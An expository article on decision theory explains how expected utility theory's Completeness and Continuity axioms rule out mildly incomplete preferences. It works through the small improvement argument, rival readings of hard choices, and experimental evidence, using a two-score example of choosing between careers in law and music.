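# Incomplete Preferences and the Axioms of Completeness and Continuity

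## Preferences, lotteries and the axioms of expected utility

An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. An agent might well rank neither outcome above the other and still be unwilling to call them exactly equally good.

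Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational preference under risk, does not allow for such an agent. On this theory, a rational agent prefers options as if they had assigned a number, a utility, to every outcome and chosen the option with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so an agent with these preferences can compare any two options. The case for the theory rests largely on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, as what *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin 2006) calls "something of a side note" to their theory of games. They derived the utilities from a few axioms about preference. One axiom, Completeness, rules out incomplete preferences, and some versions of another, Continuity, can rule out many of them less obviously. *Expected Utility* (Denti 2015) credits Robert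 Aumann with the first theory of utility without Completeness, in 1962. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires the axiom.

### Weak preference and the relations built on it

The basic relation is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that the agent takes x to be at least as good as y. The relation is reflexive (x ≽ x for every option x) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). These properties do not guarantee that two different options x and y are related, so it may be that only x ≽ y holds, only y ≽ x holds, both hold, or neither holds.

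| x ≽ y? | y ≽ x? | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x | x ≻ y |
| no | yes | strict preference for y | y ≻ x |
| yes | yes | indifference | x ∼ y |
| no | no | preferential gap | x ∥ y |

Options with a preferential gap between them are incomparable for the agent. A gap resembles indifference in that the agent has no strict preference between the options, but indifference has consequences that a gap lacks. Suppose x ∼ y and the agent strictly prefers a third option x⁺ to x. Then it must also strictly prefer x⁺ to y. Since x⁺ ≽ x and x ≽ y, transitivity gives x⁺ ≽ y. If y ≽ x⁺ also held, then x ≽ y and y ≽ x⁺ would give x ≽ x⁺, which contradicts x⁺ ≻ x. This proof fails when there is a gap between x and y, because it relies on x ≽ y, and a gap means the agent has no weak preference in either direction.

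### Lotteries and mixtures

Agents mostly choose without knowing exactly what they will get, so the theory treats their options as lotteries. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines an outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery gives each outcome in a finite set a probability of zero or more, and the probabilities add up to 1. Levin's example is a football game between Stanford and Cal, whose three outcomes are a Stanford win, a Cal win and a tie. If the teams are equally likely to win and never tie, the lottery is (1/2, 1/2, 0). With another quarterback starting for Stanford, it might be (5/9, 3/9, 1/9). A certain outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome.

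The mixture αx + (1−α)y of two lotteries x and y, where α is a probability, is itself a lottery. It gives each outcome α times its probability under x plus (1−α) times its probability under y. One way to run the mixture is to toss a biased coin that selects x with probability α and y otherwise, and then run the selected lottery. For example, *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) mixes (0.7, 0.3, 0) with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), putting weight 0.6 on the first. The first outcome has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The theory treats a two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities as the same lottery, so it cannot represent a preference for the suspense of an extra stage.

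### The four axioms

Let x, y and z be any lotteries, and let α be any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: x ≽ y or y ≽ x. Of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Independence: x ≽ y if and only if αx + (1−α)z ≽ αy + (1−α)z. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
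- Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, then there is a probability β, possibly 0 or 1, such that βx + (1−β)z ∼ y. Some mixture of the top and bottom lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one.

Whether Completeness is a strong assumption depends on what a preference is. For economists who identify preference with choice behaviour, the axiom holds automatically, given that the agent has to choose something. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of preference as a judgment that explains choice, and an agent can lack a judgment about two options and still have to pick one. Many of them therefore deny that rationality requires Completeness. A common weaker requirement, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, is that an agent's preferences be extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled without violating any of the real requirements of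 rationality, Transitivity in particular.

Fewer people doubt Transitivity, though it is stronger than it looks. Denti points out that if an agent has transitive preferences and is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by a cent or less, it is also indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can fail when a different feature is salient in each comparison, such as speed for the first pair of cars, safety for the second and beauty for the third. John Broome answers that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. This dispute doesn't affect preferential gaps, since an agent can have them and still satisfy Transitivity.

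Independence has no counterpart in the ordinary theory of consumer choice. Someone who prefers two cokes to two twinkies need not prefer two cokes and a twinkie to a coke and two twinkies, even though the second pair of bundles comes from averaging each bundle in the first pair with a bundle of two cokes and two twinkies. Goods consumed together can complement each other. But a lottery delivers only one of its prizes, so the prize that might have come instead seems irrelevant to the comparison.

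People's choices often violate Independence. In a version of Maurice Allais's famous case, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34 and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Many people take the safe option. But if tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky one. The change is the same for both options, so under Independence their preference should not have changed. It remains contested whether the people or the axiom is at fault.

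The theorem requires both directions of the "if and only if" in Independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry includes only the direction from the unmixed lotteries to the mixed ones, which is too weak. Suppose there are only two outcomes, a and b, and an agent is indifferent among all lotteries with a nonzero chance of b, but strictly prefers each of them to getting a for certain. Its preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no utility function fits them. If b had the higher utility, the agent would have to prefer a larger chance of b to a smaller one. If the utilities were equal, it would have to be indifferent between a and b.

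Levin gives an example where one might doubt Continuity, with three certain outcomes: ten dollars, nothing, and death. The axiom implies that some gamble between ten dollars and death, with a nonzero chance of death, is exactly as good as getting nothing. People often object at first that no chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and crossing a street carries a small risk of death.

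Defenders of the axioms also appeal to money pumps, which are sequences of choices in which an agent that violates an axiom pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for the first three axioms and something close to one for Continuity.

### The theorem and the construction of utilities

With a finite set of outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is this. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries x and y,

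x ≽ y if and only if Σ x(o)u(o) ≥ Σ y(o)u(o),

where x(o) is the probability of outcome o under x and the sums run over all outcomes. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The function u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit: au + c does equally well for any constant c and any positive a. The theorem establishes that such a function exists, and does not imply that the agent consults it.

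The axioms follow easily from the existence of the utility function. If expected utilities determine every preference, then Completeness and Transitivity hold because they hold for "at least as large as" among real numbers. Independence holds because the contribution of z is the same on both sides and cancels. Continuity holds because a weighted average of two numbers can take any value between them. Preferences with even a single gap therefore cannot be represented by the expected value of one utility function, so Completeness is needed however the theorem is proved.

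The other direction is harder, because a ranking of outcomes does not fix numbers whose averages mean anything. Suppose one fifty-fifty lottery has prizes numbered 2 and 4, and another has prizes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the best prize is renumbered from 5 to 10, the prizes keep their order, but the second lottery's average rises to 5 and is now the higher of the two. The numbers therefore have to reflect how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern after him, measured these distances by the risks that an agent would accept.

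Let b be a best outcome and w a worst one. With finitely many outcomes, Completeness and Transitivity guarantee that both exist. If b ∼ w, the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, and a constant utility function represents these preferences. Otherwise, set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. For any other outcome x, look for the probability α at which αb + (1−α)w ∼ x, and set u(x) = α. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the outcomes are holidays, with Cardiff best, Amsterdam worst and Bangkok in between. If the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. On a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is also three quarters of the way from worst to best.

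Independence ensures that no outcome gets two utilities. Suppose one lottery gives a 0.7 chance of b, another gives a 0.5 chance of b, and both give w otherwise. They share a 0.5 chance of b and a 0.3 chance of w, and differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to b in the first and to w in the second. By Independence, only this difference matters, and since b ≻ w, the agent prefers the first lottery. The same reasoning works for any two weights, so more weight on b is always strictly better, and the agent can be indifferent between x and the lottery for at most one weight.

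The calibration step, which shows that some weight matches x, needs both Completeness and Continuity. Once Completeness has placed x between w and b, the form of Continuity listed above gives the matching weight directly. Denti's proof is more revealing because it starts from a version of Continuity that does not mention indifference. Let A be the set of weights α for which αb + (1−α)w ≽ x, and let B be the set for which x ≽ αb + (1−α)w. The weight 1 belongs to A and the weight 0 to B. By Completeness, every weight from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of the two sets. This version of Continuity requires both sets to be closed, meaning that they contain their boundary points. Two non-empty closed sets that together cover an unbroken interval must overlap, and at any weight in the overlap the agent is indifferent between the mixture and x. Without Completeness, some weights may belong to neither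 set, so the mixture could go from worse than x to better than x without ever being exactly as good.

The last step goes from outcomes to lotteries. Take a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam. By Independence, the agent is indifferent if we replace Bangkok in this lottery with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. The new lottery gives a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, with Transitivity linking the successive replacements. Of two lotteries, the agent therefore prefers the one that reduces to the larger chance.

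Independence can be much weaker than the version used in this proof. Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed in 1953 that, given Completeness, Transitivity and the closed-set version of Continuity, it is enough to assume that an agent indifferent between x and y is also indifferent between a fifty-fifty mix of x and z and a fifty-fifty mix of y and z. Denti notes that the proof from this weaker axiom is much harder.

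### Two textbook forms of Continuity

Uyanik and Khan (2022), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, find no standard continuity assumption in economics; authors use whichever one their result needs. Textbook treatments of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem mostly use one of these two:

- The indifference form: if x ≽ y ≽ z, then βx + (1−β)z ∼ y for some β from 0 to 1.
- The Archimedean form: if x ≻ y ≻ z, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αx + (1−α)z ≻ y and y ≻ βx + (1−β)z.

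The first is the axiom in the list above. Under the second, small enough changes in probability preserve strict preferences. If x is better than y, then x mixed with a small enough chance of z is still better than y, and if y is better than z, then y is still better than z mixed with a small enough chance of x. Labels do not reliably show which form an author means, since Levin reports "Archimedean" as a name for the first.

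Suppose, using Li's numbers, that x is a sure prize, z is no prize, and y is a 0.6 chance of the prize. A weight of 0.6 on x satisfies the indifference form, because the mixture is then y itself. Weights of 0.7 and 0.5 satisfy the Archimedean form, giving one mixture better than y and one worse. The Archimedean form needs the strict preferences in its premise. Li's own axiom assumes x ≽ y ≽ z with only x ≻ z strict, which allows y to be x itself. The axiom would then require a mixture of x and z strictly better than x, which Independence rules out.

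For an agent with complete and transitive preferences that satisfy Independence, the indifference and Archimedean forms of Continuity are equivalent. If x ≻ y ≻ z, the indifference form implies that some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y, with a weight on x strictly between 0 and 1. Slightly more weight on x makes the mixture strictly better than y, and slightly less makes it strictly worse, as the Archimedean form requires.

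In the other direction, as the weight on x rises from 0, there is a threshold above which the mixture is strictly better than y. At the threshold, the mixture cannot be strictly better than y, because by the Archimedean form it would still be better with a little more z, and the threshold would be lower. Nor can it be strictly worse, because it would still be worse with a little more x, and the threshold would be higher. So the agent strictly prefers neither, and by Completeness it is indifferent. (If x ∼ y or y ∼ z, a weight on x of 1 or 0, respectively, gives a mixture indifferent to y.) Without Completeness, one form can hold while the other fails.

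## What mildly incomplete preferences are

Mildly incomplete preferences have preferential gaps that persist when either option is improved slightly but disappear when either is improved a lot. For example, someone might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and might still have none if the law firm offered an extra thousand dollars a year. But few people would stay undecided if the firm offered ten times the salary.

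To make this exact, call a change that improves an option in some respect the agent cares about a sweetening, and a change that worsens it a souring. An agent's preferences are mildly incomplete if they contain at least one gap x ∥ y, and every gap has two marks:

- Some sweetening leaves it open: there is an option x⁺ such that x⁺ ≻ x and x⁺ ∥ y.
- Some larger sweetening closes it: there is an option x⁺⁺ such that x⁺⁺ ≻ x and x⁺⁺ ≻ y.

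Both conditions must hold for y as well as for x, and for sourings with the preferences reversed. So for any two incomparable options, some option is better than both and another is worse than both.

"Mildly incomplete" is a description, not an established technical term, but both marks appear in the literature. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), which concerns what is better rather than what an agent prefers, relies on a principle called Small Improvements. It holds that one can slightly improve or worsen a life in an outcome without making that outcome comparable with any it was incomparable with before. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the second mark, reporting that people who think incomplete preferences can be rational typically hold that a large enough improvement in some respect will often settle which option is preferred.

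A gap could lack either feature. If every sweetening, however small, closed the gap, the agent would behave much as if it were indifferent between the two options. If no sweetening closed it, the options would belong to separate scales, as friendship and money do for someone who refuses to rank any friendship against any sum.

### An agent with two scores

Suppose an agent is undecided between two ways of weighing careers. One might emphasize security and the other creative freedom. Each gives every option a score between 0 and 1.

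| Option | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Law | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Music | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Teaching | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 |

The agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when both of its scores are at least as high. The preference is strict if at least one score is higher. Law has the higher first score and music has the higher second score, so there is a gap between them. There is also a gap between teaching and each of the other two careers, since teaching is higher on one score and lower on the other.

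Adding 0.01 to both scores of law gives (0.61, 0.41). The agent strictly prefers this sweetened career, law⁺, to law, but law⁺'s second score is still below music's 0.6, so there is still a gap between law⁺ and music. Adding 0.25 instead gives (0.85, 0.65), which is higher than music on both scores, so the gap closes. The smallest addition that closes it is 0.2, which makes law equal to music on the second score and higher on the first.

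A gap can be wider in one direction than the other. The agent prefers law to teaching if both of law's scores rise by 0.05, but prefers teaching to law only if both fall by 0.15.

Each of a lottery's scores is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, like an expected utility. Under suitable axioms, a set of utility functions represents an agent's incomplete preferences over lotteries in this way. We can therefore also measure a gap's width by how large a chance of the best outcome must be mixed with one option before the agent prefers it to the other. A lottery that gives a 1/4 chance of the best outcome and law otherwise scores (0.7, 0.55), so it is still incomparable with music. The agent prefers the lottery only once that chance reaches 1/3.

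### The small improvement argument

This agent has gaps because its preferences were defined that way. To argue that people have them too, philosophers mostly use the small improvement argument. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces it to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 described a woman with no preference between her virtue and 1,000 dollars, and still none when the offer rises to 1,500. Ruth Chang, who has defended the argument at greatest length, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and then adds 1,000 dollars to the lawyer's salary. With law and music, it goes like this:

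1. The agent strictly prefers neither law nor music to the other.
2. It strictly prefers law⁺ to law.
3. It does not strictly prefer law⁺ to music.
4. If it were indifferent between law and music, then, given step 2, it would strictly prefer law⁺ to music.
5. So, by steps 3 and 4, it is not indifferent between law and music.
6. So, by steps 1 and 5, there is a gap between law and music.

Step 1 describes an ordinary hard choice, and step 2 is close to trivial if the sweetening changes nothing else the agent cares about. Step 3 depends more on the case. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, support it with a high-stakes case and a low-stakes one. In the first, you can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, and you have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of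 flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but it doesn't persuade you to save your father. In the second, you are undecided between a picnic and bowling, and the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. It seems odd to say that you are now rationally required to go bowling.

Step 4 relies on a consequence of Transitivity that Raleigh calls PI-transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ∼ z, then x ≻ z. He objects that we could instead keep steps 1 to 3, assume Completeness, and conclude that Transitivity fails. Completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between law and music, since it prefers neither. But it prefers law⁺ to law and does not prefer law⁺ to music, which violates PI-transitivity. The hard case shows that the agent violates at least one of the two axioms, but gives no reason to think that it violates Completeness in particular.

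Some versions of the argument do not list Transitivity as a premise. Chang, for instance, uses the principle that equally good items can replace one another in any comparison. Raleigh replies that this principle entails PI-transitivity, since if y and z are equally good and x is better than y, substitution makes x better than z. He says the same of a version by Messerli and Reuter, who write the relation between law and music as "=" and claim to need only first-order logic. First-order logic allows the substitution only if the options are identical, and law and music are different careers even if they are equally good.

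van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. They also extend it to changes other than improvements. Suppose that neither x nor y is strictly preferred to the other, and change x slightly to get x\*:

- Small improvement: x\* is better than x but not better than y. There is a gap between x and y if and only if PI-transitivity holds among the three options.
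- Small deterioration: x\* is worse than x, but y is not better than x\*. The condition is then IP-transitivity: if x ∼ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.
- Neutral variant: x\* is exactly as good as x, but is better or worse than y. The condition is then the transitivity of indifference.

Their example of a neutral variant involves a music lover who has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and a Bob Dylan concert. She is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's show the following night, but she prefers the second show to the opera because of one song he played there.

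The "if and only if" makes Raleigh's point precise, because anyone who infers a gap from a small improvement has to accept PI-transitivity for those options. One could instead assume that indifference is transitive, though. In the career example, music is neither better nor worse than either law or law⁺. If the agent were indifferent between music and both of them, law and law⁺ would be equally good, which they are not. So there is a gap between music and at least one of law and law⁺, but this argument doesn't show which.

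Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere. Without some such assumption, the cases fit a complete ranking on which the agent strictly prefers law⁺ to law and is indifferent between music and each of them. This ranking violates Transitivity but contains no cycle of strict preferences, and the agent can choose an option it weakly prefers to every alternative. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the cases don't establish incompleteness. They add that incomplete preferences need not prevent rational choice if they are Suzumura-consistent, whereas a complete ranking that violates Transitivity may expose the agent to a money pump.

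So the small improvement argument is only as strong as the case for keeping Transitivity rather than Completeness. That case has some support. Broome claims that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", and no similar claim is obviously available for Completeness. The complete ranking just described also seems an odd account of the career choice, because it implies that the agent regards music as exactly as good as both law and a better version of law.

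### Other readings of a hard choice

Small sweetenings are a good way to tell a gap from indifference, because indifference never survives one. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences* (2022) calls indifference a "knife edge" for this reason. In the career example, someone is indifferent between law and another option only if that option's scores are exactly (0.6, 0.4). In everyday speech, people blur the distinction by calling themselves indifferent whenever they don't mind which option they get.

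The test is less good at ruling out ignorance. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a rational person facing a hard choice should judge only that they are uncertain which relation holds, not that neither option is better. Suppose an agent's true ranking uses a weighted average of the two scores, with a definite weight w on the first, but the agent has no idea what w is. Law then has a value of 0.4 + 0.2w and music a value of 0.6 − 0.2w, so law is better if w is above 0.5. After a sweetening of 0.01, law⁺ is better than music if w is above 0.475, and the agent still can't tell which is better. After a sweetening of 0.25, law is better whatever w is. This agent would describe its preferences and respond to both sweetenings just as the agent with gaps would.

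Unlike an agent with incomplete preferences, an ignorant agent has something to find out. It may be wrong about its own ranking, and learning w would settle the choice without changing the ranking. Regan's reading is plausible for questions with an independent answer, such as which career would make someone happier. It is harder to see what could fix an exact w for an agent's own preferences if nothing in its judgments or dispositions does.

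Observers also need to know whether an agent's preferences have gaps or are complete but only partly known. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, contrast "absence of knowledge" with "knowledge of absence". Suppose an observer learns that an agent prefers neither b nor c to a. If the agent has a complete ranking without ties, it must prefer a to both. If its preferences may have gaps, the observer can conclude only that it prefers neither b nor c to a.

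A third reading, which John Broome has defended, treats hard choices as cases of vagueness. A range of values of w is equally admissible and none is the hidden true value, much as no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest. On a standard treatment of vagueness, a statement is determinately true if it is true for every admissible value. For each admissible w, the agent prefers law, prefers music or is indifferent. So it is determinately true that one of these relations holds, although none of them determinately holds. Only an agent with a gap, for whom all three relations determinately fail to hold, violates Completeness.

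This affects the dispute about the small improvement argument. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) argues that the standard money-pump argument for Transitivity works if rationality allows indeterminate preferences but requires complete ones, and fails if rationality allows incomplete preferences. If he is right, a defender of gaps needs some other reason to prefer Transitivity when answering Raleigh, because the money-pump argument fails if the defender's conclusion is true.

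Chang draws a different conclusion from the same cases. She thinks two things can be related in a fourth way besides "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", which she calls parity, and law and music may be on a par. Items on a par are comparable, whereas most authors understand a gap as the absence of any comparison. Her view is most tempting for mild gaps, because a large enough raise settles the choice between law and music, which suggests that the two were roughly level to begin with. Derek Parfit and James Griffin used similar notions of rough comparability and rough equality.

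Chang's reading does not change the formal definition. If law and music are on a par, the agent weakly prefers neither to the other, so the pair counts as a preferential gap. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability identically for their purposes. The distinction matters more for whether an agent can justify its choice, because incomparability seems to leave the agent with no basis for choosing. But even an agent with gaps can pick a maximal option, one to which it strictly prefers no available alternative. Law, music and teaching are all maximal if those are the only careers on offer.

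### Aumann's doubt and the evidence of choice

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called Completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Several of them describe people inaccurately, but Completeness is the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". On this view, an agent that lacks a preference between law and music has not made a mistake that further thought would have to correct. Cailloux and Destercke quote von Neumann and Morgenstern as also finding it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid is an appropriate idealization, or even a convenient one.

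Bales and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. An agent's actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, but the agent can perform only finitely many computations in its lifetime. It may therefore be impossible for the agent to have coherent preferences over all these outcomes, and rationality can't require the impossible. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can determine infinitely many preferences. An agent that always prefers more money to less has a complete ranking of all sums of money without having considered each one. The argument is stronger when no such rule captures what the agent cares about. Bales and colleagues don't expect it to persuade defenders of the orthodox theory.

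These doubts don't arise for economists who identify preference with choice. Their view is hard to refute as a claim about what "preference" means. Raleigh cites a survey that found 30 definitions of the word, some in terms of choice and others in terms of mental states. But on the economists' view, no choice can violate Completeness, so the axiom gives no guidance on how to choose well.

The definition also doesn't ensure that the other axioms hold. Suppose the two-score agent sometimes picks law and sometimes music when offered both, does the same with law⁺ and music, and always picks law⁺ over law. An observer who infers preferences from these choices will conclude that the agent is indifferent between music and law, and between music and law⁺, but prefers law⁺ to law. This is the complete but intransitive ranking that van Hees and colleagues describe. *Matching with Incomplete Preferences*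 makes the general point that incomparability can't be distinguished from indifference if choices are the basic data and preferences may be intransitive.

An agent with gaps can also choose as if it had none. If it settles every hard choice by averaging each option's two scores, it will always choose law⁺ (average 0.51) over music (average 0.5). Its choices then fit a single utility function, although it still judges neither career to be better.

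### What experiments can detect

Testing whether preferences are incomplete requires a definition of preference that people could fail to satisfy. Cailloux and Destercke suggest that a person prefers one option to another if they feel an intuitive attraction to it that lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. They count an equal attraction to both options as a weak preference each way. Under this definition, if people's preferences are complete, they will give stable answers about every pair of options.

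People often don't choose consistently. Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people facing the same choice repeatedly sometimes pick one option and sometimes the other. This alone might only be noise around a complete ranking, but systematic shifts are harder to explain that way. Cailloux and Destercke describe a 1988 study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in which subjects compared two programs for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000. Of the 104 subjects asked to choose between them, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 subjects saw both figures for one program but only one for the other, and filled in the missing figure to make the two programs equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases.

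If the two groups were alike, roughly a third or more of people would have revealed a different preference under the other procedure. Cailloux and Destercke take results like this to show that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. The same figures could also arise if people have a complete ranking and at least one of the procedures distorts it.

Other experiments test for gaps more directly. Deparis and colleagues (2012) let subjects say that two options were incomparable. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) proposed counting two options as incomparable if a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, so this test separates gaps from indifference. But a person who has a ranking and hopes to discover it would also pay, so the test can't distinguish gaps from ignorance of one's own ranking. Messerli and Reuter (2016)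 gave people hard cases like those in the small improvement argument. Raleigh reports that their results suggest a large majority would violate Transitivity, which fits his reversed argument at least as well as the original.

The most detailed recent figures come from Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*. They reanalysed a 2014 experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three assets whose prices changed from round to round. Each asset paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. A comparison group of 168 subjects did an otherwise identical experiment, knowing that all three states were equally likely.

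Dembo and colleagues looked for two kinds of inconsistency. The first is a pairwise conflict, where a subject picks portfolio x when y was affordable with money to spare, and in another round picks y when x was affordable. They read this as a failure of Completeness. The second is a longer cycle of choices that contains no pairwise conflict, which they read as a failure of Transitivity. The second kind can occur only with a third asset, because with two assets, choices that contain a cycle always contain a pairwise conflict too.

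Of the 154 subjects, 20 were perfectly consistent. The other 134 had at least one pairwise conflict, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no pairwise conflict. The median subject had 4 pairwise conflicts out of 1,225 pairs of rounds. The median was also 4 in the comparison group, so not knowing the probabilities seems to have made little difference. The conflicts were mostly small. For the median subject, shrinking every budget by 3.6% would have removed them all, compared with 3.1% in the comparison group.

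These conflicts have the structure of a small improvement case. When the subject picked x, they could have had a sweetened y, meaning y plus some extra money. An agent with a mild gap between x and y could pick x over the sweetened y in one round and y over x in another without ever taking an option it liked less. Most conflicts also had a low cost, which fits this explanation because a large sweetening would have made such an agent prefer the sweetened y to x.

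A careless click can also produce a pairwise conflict, and a subject who settled every gap in their preferences by a fixed rule would show no conflicts. Inferring incompleteness from a pairwise conflict also requires an assumption that rules out complete rankings with intransitive indifference, because a subject who was indifferent between x and y, and also between x and the sweetened y, could have made the same two choices.

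## How the standard axioms exclude mild incompleteness

Completeness excludes all preferential gaps by definition, including mild ones. Someone who shares Aumann's doubts about the axiom might drop it and keep Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Whether this allows mild gaps depends on the form of Continuity. The indifference form still excludes them. The Archimedean form does not exclude them on its own, but it does when combined with a second condition that looks just as innocuous.

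### Continuity as exact indifference

The agent that gives every career two scores might face a choice between music, which scores (0.4, 0.6), and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. The best outcome scores (1, 1) and the worst (0, 0), so the gamble scores (p, p). If p is 0.6 or more, the gamble is at least as high as music on both scores and higher on one, so the agent prefers the gamble. If p is 0.4 or less, it prefers music for the same reason. For every p strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, the gamble is higher on the first score and lower on the second, so there is a gap in which the agent prefers neither.

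The agent ranks music between the best and worst outcomes, so the indifference form of Continuity requires some mixture of those outcomes to be exactly as good as music. But the agent is not indifferent at any value of p, since p would have to equal both 0.4 and 0.6. The agent therefore violates this axiom as well as Completeness.

The same thing happens with any mild gap. Suppose x ∥ y, and let t be better than both and s worse than both. The indifference form implies that some mixture of t and s is exactly as good as x and that some mixture of them is exactly as good as y. Since t ≻ s, Independence implies that these two mixtures are ranked by their weight on t. By Transitivity, x and y are ranked in the same way, which contradicts x ∥ y.

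So anyone who accepts Transitivity, Independence and the indifference form rules out mild gaps without assuming Completeness. This isn't very surprising, because the indifference form asserts that an exact equivalent exists, and a person whose preferences have such gaps denies that. Uyanik and Khan similarly complain that Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 essays on economic theory "mask" continuity in a postulate about equivalent mixtures. A fairer test would use conditions that concern only small changes in probability.

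### The gamble at exactly 0.6

There are three such conditions, which McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, state as follows for any lotteries x, y and z:

- Archimedean condition: if x ≻ y ≻ z, then (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1. A strict preference survives a small enough chance of something worse than both options.
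- Strengthened Archimedean condition: if x ≻ y, then (1−ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1, whatever z is. The preference also survives a small enough chance of something incomparable with y.
- Mixture continuity: if εx + (1−ε)y ≻ z for every ε above 0, up to and including 1, then y ≽ z. If lotteries arbitrarily close to y on a line of mixtures are all preferred to z, then y is at least as good as z.

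The first condition is half of the textbook Archimedean axiom, which also requires y to remain better than z mixed with a little x. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that, given Independence, the first half implies the second. Given Independence, mixture continuity is also equivalent to the closed-set axiom that Herstein and Milnor used.

Whether the two-score agent satisfies these conditions depends on whether it prefers the gamble with p = 0.6 to music. This gamble scores (0.6, 0.6), which is higher than music on the first score and equal on the second. Under the lenient rule, which the agent has followed so far, it prefers an option that is at least as high on both scores and higher on one, so it prefers the gamble. Adding a chance of the worst outcome, however small, lowers both of the gamble's scores. A tiny chance, such as one in a billion, is enough to bring the second score below 0.6 and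 turn the preference into a gap. Since music is better than the worst outcome, the Archimedean condition fails.

On a more demanding rule, the agent strictly prefers one option to another only if both its scores are higher, and is indifferent only between options with the same two scores. The gamble at 0.6 is then incomparable with music. But the agent prefers every gamble with p above 0.6 to music, and these gambles come arbitrarily close to the one at 0.6. Mixture continuity would require the gamble at 0.6 to be at least as good as music, so this condition fails instead.

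| Condition | Lenient rule | Demanding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | fails | fails |
| Indifference form of Continuity | fails | fails |
| Archimedean condition | fails | holds |
| Strengthened Archimedean condition | fails | holds |
| Mixture continuity | holds | fails |

The Archimedean conditions hold on the demanding rule because a lead on both scores survives mixing in a small enough chance of any other lottery. If x is ahead of y by at least 0.05 on each score, for example, mixing in a 1% chance of another lottery lowers x's scores by at most 0.01, so x stays ahead. The textbook Archimedean form, which mentions only strict preferences, therefore holds too. Yet law and music are still incomparable, and they remain so after small sweetenings but not after large ones. So that form of Continuity doesn't exclude gaps, even together with Transitivity and Independence, and a textbook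 that uses it needs Completeness as a separate assumption.

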